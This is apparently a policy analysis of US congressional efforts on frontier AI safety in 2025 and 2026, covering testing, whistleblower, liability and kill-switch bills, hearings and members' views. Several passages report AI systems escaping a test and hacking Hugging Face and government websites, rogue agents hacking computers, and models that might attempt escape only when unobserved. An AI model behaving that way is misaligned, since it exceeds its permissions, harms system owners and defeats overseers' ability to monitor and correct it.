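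Regulatory capture is a real risk, but it is mostly a reason to write a law carefully. Congress could exempt small developers, fund independent testing and publish the results. Leaving safety to the companies would not avoid the problem, because a company has more control over rules it sets itself than over even a captured regulator.

Trump made nearly the opposite argument. In a post that Solender linked to, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules can't both ruin the leading AI companies and entrench them, and Sacks's claim that they would entrench them is more plausible. If Trump were right, though, the executives would be asking for something against their own interest, which is usually a reason to take a warning more seriously.

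### Slow tests and leaked secrets

Opponents made this case less often in public, but it may be the best objection to S. 2938 as Hawley and Blumenthal wrote it, with no deadline for testing, no new money and no security rules for model weights. *Reason* raised a similar objection when it complained about handing information to the Energy Department. When Cruz objected to a different testing bill in 2026, he said it would give too much authority to a new board and the Commerce Department.

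Most of these problems are fixable. The Romney bill of 2024 limited each review to 90 days. Cruz's own bill has an even better rule, under which an agency that misses its deadline loses its chance to object. A testing law could likewise let a developer go ahead if officials had not finished in time.

The secrecy problem is harder to dismiss, but opposing a law does not solve it. If the reports about the NSA are right, officials were already examining unreleased models by 2026, and Congress had not written the security rules. Roll Call reported that Lori Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte, wanted the work done in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus".

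### Critics who wanted more, or something else

S. 2938 was praised, rather than opposed as too weak, in a post on the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders think superintelligence would probably kill everyone. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) called the bill "an exciting step" with "a handful of small issues". The post gave its author's personal view, which was that the bill would be a valuable foundation because it would keep the government informed about a fast-changing technology. A well-informed agency is a sensible first request for someone who expects to need much stronger measures later.

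The calls for stronger regulation came from Democrats, mostly in 2026. Maria Cantwell said she opposed a light-touch approach and would oppose overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. In October she published principles that included a federal role in AI testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Other critics think that talk of catastrophe distracts from harm that AI is already doing. The researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made this case in 2023, in response to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wanted regulators to focus on the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. Their argument predates the 2025 bills, and no critic who shares their view seems to have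 singled one out.

The worry has some force, because committees have little time and a hearing on superintelligence leaves less of it for deepfakes. But Hawley and Blumenthal worked on both advanced risks and present harms. Their testing bill covers jobs and civil liberties, and they cosponsored a bill to stop companies from training AI on copyrighted work without permission. Reason thought that bill would cripple developers. Congress has more often neglected advanced risks than present harms. The Blackburn-Cruz compromise, for example, spared laws protecting children and singers but not laws on frontier safety.

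### Late 2026

On September 12, 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, called for more government oversight. Altman had argued against mandatory vetting in May 2025.

Trump's "HOAX" post followed two days later. In another post he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Roll Call reported. Johnson said the companies could "self-police", and that the country would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development. None of the 2025 bills had proposed a moratorium on development. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until the House had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, but he did not commit to any legislation.

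On September 29 Trump and Johnson had lunch with AI executives at the White House. Trump and the executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which made each company responsible for its own safety and acknowledged that turning some of the commitment's steps into law "may make sense" over time. Trump called it "morally binding". Asked why the companies deserved to regulate themselves, he said, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

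The same day in the Senate, Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill, which any senator can block. His bill would have created an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards and given it access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected. He said he shared the concern about AI safety and was still working on his own catastrophic risk bill with Thune and Klobuchar. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and wanted any federal standard to deal with state laws too.

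Cruz had moved a long way from his position of May 2025, when even benign regulation worried him, but he still had no bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that he and Klobuchar had both said their talks were at a standstill and the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated. His complaint that Warner was rushing was partly fair, since Warner's bill did not yet have a number. But S. 2938 had been in Cruz's committee for exactly a year, which was long enough to hold a markup.

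OpenAI was the company most supportive of Cruz's talks, according to Gold and Wu (2026) in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. This is consistent with donations by OpenAI's president to the super PAC Leading the Future, because both the super PAC and the draft bill favored a national standard that would override state laws. Executives who ask for regulation may be trying to avoid state laws such as California's.

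The super PAC did badly in November. Two groups linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". The super PAC had grown cautious by then. Stan reported that it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributed this caution to public anger about data centers and jobs. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

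By November 20, Senate Democrats were debating how to pass AI safeguards quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day at the start of December. Amodei had by then outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, which Sacks called regulatory capture.

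## What the record shows about opinion in Congress

A committee chair can stop a bill by ignoring it, so the failure of a 2025 proposal is weak evidence that most members disagreed with it. Better evidence comes from who signed on to the bills, what members said in public, and whether the same people were still working on the subject in 2026. This evidence suggests that by the end of 2025, only about 15 or 20 of the 535 members had publicly expressed worry about AI causing a catastrophe or escaping human control. Many more would support a measure on advanced AI for other reasons, such as concern about China, children's safety or dislike of technology companies.

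### The 2025 cases compared

For bills, the table counts sponsors in the named chamber. For the hearing, it counts the members who raised loss of control, and for the moratorium, the senators who voted to remove it.

| Measure | Date in 2025 | Support by party | Share of chamber | Whom it binds | Risk it names | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1792, whistleblowers | May 15 | 3 R, 4 D | 7% of the Senate | Employers | Danger to public safety, health or national security; theft of AI | In committee; filed again in 2026 as a defense bill amendment |
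| H.R. 3919, AI security | June 11 | 2 R, 2 D | 0.9% of the House | The NSA | Theft of AI | A weaker provision became law |
| China committee hearing | June 25 | 2 R, 2 D | 0.9% of the House | Nobody | Loss of control, among many others | Hearing |
| Vote on state AI laws | July 1 | 99 to 1 | 99% of the Senate | Nobody; it left states free to regulate | Harm to children, performers and consumers | Senate adopted the amendment |
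| S. 2604, AGI committee | July 31 | 1 R | 1% of the Senate | The Pentagon | AGI in an adversary's hands | A revised version became law |
| S. 2938, testing | September 29 | 2 R, 1 D | 3% of the Senate | Developers of the largest models | Loss of control, weapons, lost jobs and liberties | In committee |

The number of sponsors was a poor predictor of success. Congress enacted a version of S. 2604, which had one sponsor, within five months, while S. 1792, which had seven, never got a markup. The two proposals that became law imposed requirements only on the government, and each had a sponsor on a committee that writes an annual bill.

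At least 11 senators, five Republicans and six Democrats, sponsored one or more of the three Senate bills and the Senate version of H.R. 3919. Only Hawley and Blackburn sponsored more than one. Senators seem to have considered each bill separately rather than as part of a single effort against catastrophic risk, since otherwise more of them would probably have sponsored two or three.

### What a signature, a question or a vote can show

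Signing a bill is a public act that voters can hold a member to later. But it requires almost nothing of the member, and a cosponsor may not share the sponsor's reasons. The count of cosponsors also leaves out members who would have voted yes. Sponsors often recruit only a few colleagues, and members have little reason to join a bill that a chair plans to ignore. S. 1792, with seven names on it, therefore has at least seven supporters in the Senate.

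Questions at a hearing can reveal more because members choose what to ask, but most members get only five minutes, and witnesses influence the discussion. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger Zvi praised much of what Jack Clark told the China committee in June 2025 but complained that Clark kept stopping short of the gravest risks and emphasizing lesser concerns. A blunter witness from Anthropic might have drawn more questions about loss of control from the same members.

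Roll-call votes force members to take a position, but Congress held none in 2025 on a measure that dealt only with catastrophic risk. The Senate's vote on the moratorium on state AI laws is a poor guide to what senators believed about that risk. Thom Tillis was the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, yet when Trump called the danger a hoax in September 2026, Tillis objected to the word. Roll Call reported that he wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself, in something like a Manhattan Project, and thought Congress could then write some of the results into law.

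### Counting what members have said

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, is the most complete count of members' views. For the post, a Claude model searched for every member's public statements on AI. An OpenAI model then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a threat to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China. Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, or 28% of Congress.

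The post lists 21 members who take AGI seriously: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent. Their conclusions differ by party. According to the post's short descriptions, 14 of the 21, or 2.6% of Congress, show at least some concern about safety, and only four of those are Republicans: Hawley, Moran, Rounds and Dan Crenshaw of Texas. Six of the other seven are Republicans who mainly want to win the race with China. One of them is Eric Burlison, so he was probably thinking about competition when he submitted the article about AlphaEvolve to a House hearing in September 2025.

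The list overlaps little with the sponsors of the 2025 bills. Only four of the 11 Senate sponsors are on it: Hawley, Blumenthal, Rounds and Elissa Slotkin. The post describes Slotkin, who cosponsored the whistleblower bill, as worried mostly about losing to China. Chuck Grassley, who wrote that bill, isn't on the list. Neal Dunn isn't either, although he asked Clark whether his own computer might turn on him. Jill Tokuda is on the list, though the post notes that her inclusion is based on very few statements.

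The author calls these scores noisy and reports that spot checks found at least one minor error in Claude's quotations. A commenter who works in policy warned that public statements are different from beliefs, and that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. The count could also be too low, since a member who privately fears superintelligence may not say so publicly to avoid sounding like a science fiction fan.

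### Surveys of aides and officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023. No comparable survey of members of Congress appears to exist, and the surveys of their staff cover somewhat different questions.

In a survey on who should regulate AI, 57% of the congressional aides who responded wanted a reasonable combination of federal and state rules, according to HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*. Support was nearly the same among Republican aides (57.5%) and Democratic aides (57%). Congress has about 12,000 aides with an average age of 27, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). If the sample is representative, the result helps explain why attempts to override state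 laws met resistance from Republicans as well as Democrats. It does not show how many aides fear a catastrophe.

One survey that did ask about catastrophe covered 111 national security practitioners and policymakers. Most expected AGI-like systems within a few years, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. The think tank's announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reports that a majority thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI.

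That result is striking from people whose careers focus on America's rivals, but it doesn't measure opinion in Congress. Only 17% of the respondents, or about 19 people, had ever worked in or for Congress, and 93% had already dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, according to the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, supported the survey.

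Many members may have no settled view. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* points out that lawmakers and their staff are rarely at the leading edge of science and technology, even though the American system relies on Congress to write the laws. A member with no opinion will usually follow party leaders or a trusted colleague, which gives a few well-informed members disproportionate influence.

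### Was belief in catastrophe growing?

The best comparison with an earlier year does not show that belief in the risk grew in Congress in 2025. Five senators sponsored Romney's bill of December 2024, while S. 2938 has three sponsors. Both would impose federal evaluation on the developers of the largest models. The comparison is unfair to S. 2938, because Hawley and Blumenthal required tests for loss of control, which Romney's group had left out, and a bolder bill would naturally have fewer sponsors.

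Members' statements are slightly better evidence that concern is growing. Moran, Dunn, Tokuda and Krishnamoorthi all asked about losing control of AI at one hearing in June, which Transformer wrote would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. Yet Hawley and Blumenthal did not mention loss of control in their statements launching S. 2938, and the NDAA's negotiators removed "artificial general intelligence" from the name of the Pentagon committee. Politicians would have had less reason to avoid the subject if they thought fear of runaway AI was spreading.

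The evidence for 2025 points much more to a handful of committed members. Three of the most safety-minded have technical training, according to *What Washington Says About AGI*. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, is a physicist who used neural networks in particle research in the 1990s. Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, enrolled in a master's program in machine learning in his seventies. Beyer has criticized the argument that someone can always unplug the machine, and technical training probably made all three harder to reassure with it.

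Despite his commitment, Lieu had no AI safety measure of his own enacted in 2025, while parts of the bills from Rounds and LaHood, which came from concern with military strength and Chinese spying, became law. The influence of a few committed members can explain why Congress discussed loss of control, but not why it passed the provisions it did.

### Competition with China

Framing a proposal around China helped. H.R. 3919 went to the House Intelligence Committee, chaired by Rick Crawford of Arkansas. The LessWrong list describes him as taking AGI seriously but worrying only about losing the race, so he had good reason to like a bill against Chinese theft. According to *What Washington Says About AGI*, most members who talk about AI bring up China, and the most conservative members are more likely than the most progressive to talk exclusively about China.

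It is harder to tell whether the framing was necessary, because both enacted proposals also placed no restrictions on American AI companies. The limits on investment in Chinese AI suggest that the framing mattered, because they restricted private companies, while no 2025 law did so to make American models safer.

Hawley encountered the same preference in September 2026, when he chaired a Senate hearing on rogue American AI agents that had hacked into American computers. The witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher whose exit agreement had helped inspire the whistleblower bill. Roll Call reported that Hawley's fellow Republicans mostly stressed competition. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wants to destroy the American way of life. Ashley Moody, also of Florida, was a partial exception because she asked about incident reporting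 and transparency.

Concerns other than China can also unite the parties. Bills to protect children from AI have done well in committee without relying on concern about China, which suggests a different motive.

### Anger at technology companies

On September 29, 2025, the same day he introduced S. 2938, Sen. Josh Hawley also introduced the AI LEAD Act, S. 2937, with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. The act would classify AI systems as products and let people sue when one harms them, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. At present, whether software counts as a product is often argued in court, and a company can win by persuading a judge that it sold a service.

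The bill covers both the developer of a system and the "deployer", the business that uses it. Congress.wiki lists separate sections on the liability of each, a title on unconscionable limits on liability, and another that would make foreign AI providers register an agent. According to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake & Andersson, the bill would override state law only where the two conflict, so it would set a minimum standard. S. 2938, the testing bill, would have officials look for dangers in advance. The liability bill takes nearly the opposite approach, leaving companies to look for dangers and holding them liable for harm from those they miss.

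Durbin presented the liability bill as a way to protect children online. "Big Tech's time to police itself is over," he said in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.

A month later Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025) lists Blumenthal, Katie Britt (Republican, Alabama), Mark Warner and Chris Murphy (Democrat, Connecticut) as cosponsors. On the day he introduced the bill, Hawley said the Senate chamber should have a sign reading "Bought and paid for by Big Tech" (The Washington Times, 2025).

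The Judiciary Committee passed the GUARD Act unanimously on April 30, 2026, six months after its introduction, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). S. 2938 has waited more than twice as long for a markup. Part of the difference is who chairs the committees, since Grassley, an ally on whistleblowers, leads Judiciary and Cruz leads Commerce. But the unanimous vote to put criminal penalties on AI companies also shows that Republican senators will regulate the industry if the victims are children. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the committee vote. Supporters of S. 2938 can't point to similar victims because the disaster they want to prevent hasn't happened.

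Hawley has attacked technology companies before, and hostility to the industry is probably part of the reason for S. 2938, but it does not explain the bill's contents. A senator who only wanted to punish companies could have stopped at a liability bill, without asking the Energy Department about self-replication or scheming. *What Washington Says About AGI* also quotes Hawley as saying that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". He seems to distrust both the companies and what they are trying to build.

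Anger at technology companies may matter most because it can lead senators to wider concerns about AI. A senator who has concluded that a company hid the dangers of its chatbots can want to know what else it might be hiding without believing in superintelligence. By early October 2026, each of the five senators who launched the GUARD Act had also sponsored a bill with a wider aim than protecting children. Hawley and Blumenthal had sponsored S. 2938, Warner had introduced a bill on testing frontier models in July 2026, and Murphy had joined Hawley on a bill about liability for hacking by AI agents. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that Britt joined Coons, Schatz and James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, on a transparency bill that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. Coons and Schatz had also cosponsored the whistleblower bill.

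### What advocacy groups contributed

A few organizations appear repeatedly in this history. Americans for Responsible Innovation supported Romney's bill in 2024, the whistleblower and testing bills in 2025, and a 2026 bill to require an off switch for advanced AI. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network testified in 2025 and also endorsed the 2026 bill. The groups gave members of Congress witnesses, endorsements and polls, which are useful to offices with few technical staff.

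These groups' influence is hard to measure, because a group that endorses a bill may have helped write it or may only have liked it. The clearest sign of influence is Tokuda's question about existential threats, which echoed Beall's written statement.

Congress also influenced advocates, who learned to talk in ways that members liked. In June 2025, Beall told members that the race to superintelligence was "humanity against time and our own creation". A year later, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, quoted him as saying "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" and arguing that an off switch would help American AI accelerate. Connor Leahy of the advocacy group ControlAI was the bluntest of the supporters quoted there. He called the bill a step in the right direction but said that the risk of human extinction needed more work.

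The same announcement cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed way to shut down powerful AI. The bill had two sponsors at its launch, or 0.5% of the House. These figures exaggerate the gap between voters and Congress, because agreeing with a pollster is easy and few voters would oppose an off switch if nobody mentioned its drawbacks. The gap still suggests that fear of voters did not keep other members from sponsoring the bill. Party leaders, donors and a crowded schedule are more likely reasons.

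### The same members in 2026

Nathaniel Moran is the best example of a member whose interest lasted. His AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, would require developers of the most advanced models to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The department would have to notify Congress of the gravest within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) dates the bill to June 25, 2026, exactly a year after Moran questioned Clark about AI that builds its successors. It lists no other sponsor and no action beyond referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The LessWrong post describes the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, as another member who takes AGI seriously but cares only about the race with China.

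On July 23, Moran and Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm. Lieu was still asking for support in September, and there is no sign that a committee had voted on the bill by early December.

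Jay Obernolte, who led the House version of the whistleblower bill, worked with Lori Trahan on a much larger proposal. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed their June draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat also undercut it.

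The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would make large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, says the bill defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The post also noted that a company under pressure to report fewer escape attempts could train its model to stop trying, or could end up with one that tries only when unobserved. The bill's drafters seem to have expected this, since the duty to report deception applies to behavior outside planned tests.

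By December Trahan had a new version of the FRONTIER Act that did not preempt stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte was not a sponsor of it, though Trahan said they were still talking. Obernolte had wanted a national standard from the start, and the bill may have lost its main Republican sponsor because it dropped preemption.

In the Senate, Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz discussed a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that federal courts would have a role if the government wanted to block a model. The Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants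 to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The talks stalled that month, and no bill from the group appears to have emerged by early December.

Hawley took up liability again around October 1, when he and Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. There is no sign of a vote on this bill either. At the hearing where Hawley promoted it, Blumenthal was still urging senators to support S. 2938.

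Krishnamoorthi is the main exception to this persistence, since his AGI Safety Act is missing. Dunn and Tokuda also do not seem to have followed their questions at the June 2025 hearing with bills of their own. Of the four, only Moran clearly turned his concern about loss of control into legislation.

### Earlier work and the incidents of 2026

Dates help show whether a member who introduced a safety bill in late 2026 was continuing work from 2025 or reacting to the news. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test and hacked into Hugging Face, and further disclosures in September involved government websites. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) linked such attacks to fears that AI could evade human control altogether.

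Rep. Nathaniel Moran's incident bill is the strongest evidence for the earlier work. It came about a month before the kill switch bill, and so before OpenAI's disclosure. It deals with systems that evade oversight and speed up their own development, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. He had raised the same subjects at the 2025 hearing. The evidence is imperfect because, by the time he introduced the bill, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models whose hacking abilities alarmed officials, though Moran had asked his questions long before that.

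The kill switch bill was probably both a reaction to recent incidents and the result of earlier work. Lieu's office presented it as a response to the OpenAI and Anthropic episodes, and it came only days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to an article his office republished as *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Lawmakers and five supporting groups can rarely agree on a bill and its endorsements in a few days, so they had probably been working on it already. The incident gave them a reason to release it and an easily understood example.

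The incidents also gave Hawley and Blumenthal a reason to press for a vote on S. 2938 in September 2026. They did not need a new bill because S. 2938 already covered loss of control. Solender found that the warnings had "breathed new life" into existing bipartisan proposals, and noted that the parties cooperate most often in crises. Without the 2025 bills, members would have spent those weeks drafting, but Congress did not pass anything, so the time saved has not yet made a practical difference.

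The incidents probably did more to widen the group and strengthen its demands. None of the main 2025 bills would have let the government block a model's release. By December 4, 2026, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills that would, none of which would override stronger state laws. One was Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Another was the MONITOR Act, in which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed outright licensing. The third was the SAFE AI Act, published in draft by Beyer, Sara Jacobs (Democrat, California) and Celeste Maloy (Republican, Utah). It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, have models tested even before internal use, and let officials limit how fast a company's models improve. Apart from emergency orders to halt a model, most of the act would take 18 months to come into force.

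Beyer's part in the draft came partly from his years of studying the subject. The election also mattered because Democrats had just won back control of Congress. They could hope to schedule their own hearings and markups in January, and they had less need to give up state laws in exchange for Republican votes in committee. A bill's stronger language in December may therefore reflect who expected to control the committees as much as any change of mind about AI.

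Republican opinion moved less. On September 15, a few days after the industry's leaders publicly called for more oversight, Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch, several of them told Roll Call. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the party's second-ranking senator, saw no proposal close to a vote. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the chance to act before the midterms as essentially gone.

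By then, Moran was trying to persuade fellow Republicans by appealing to their party's interests. In an op-ed that Hashim and colleagues describe, he argued that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast. Maloy was the only Republican on any of the three December bills.
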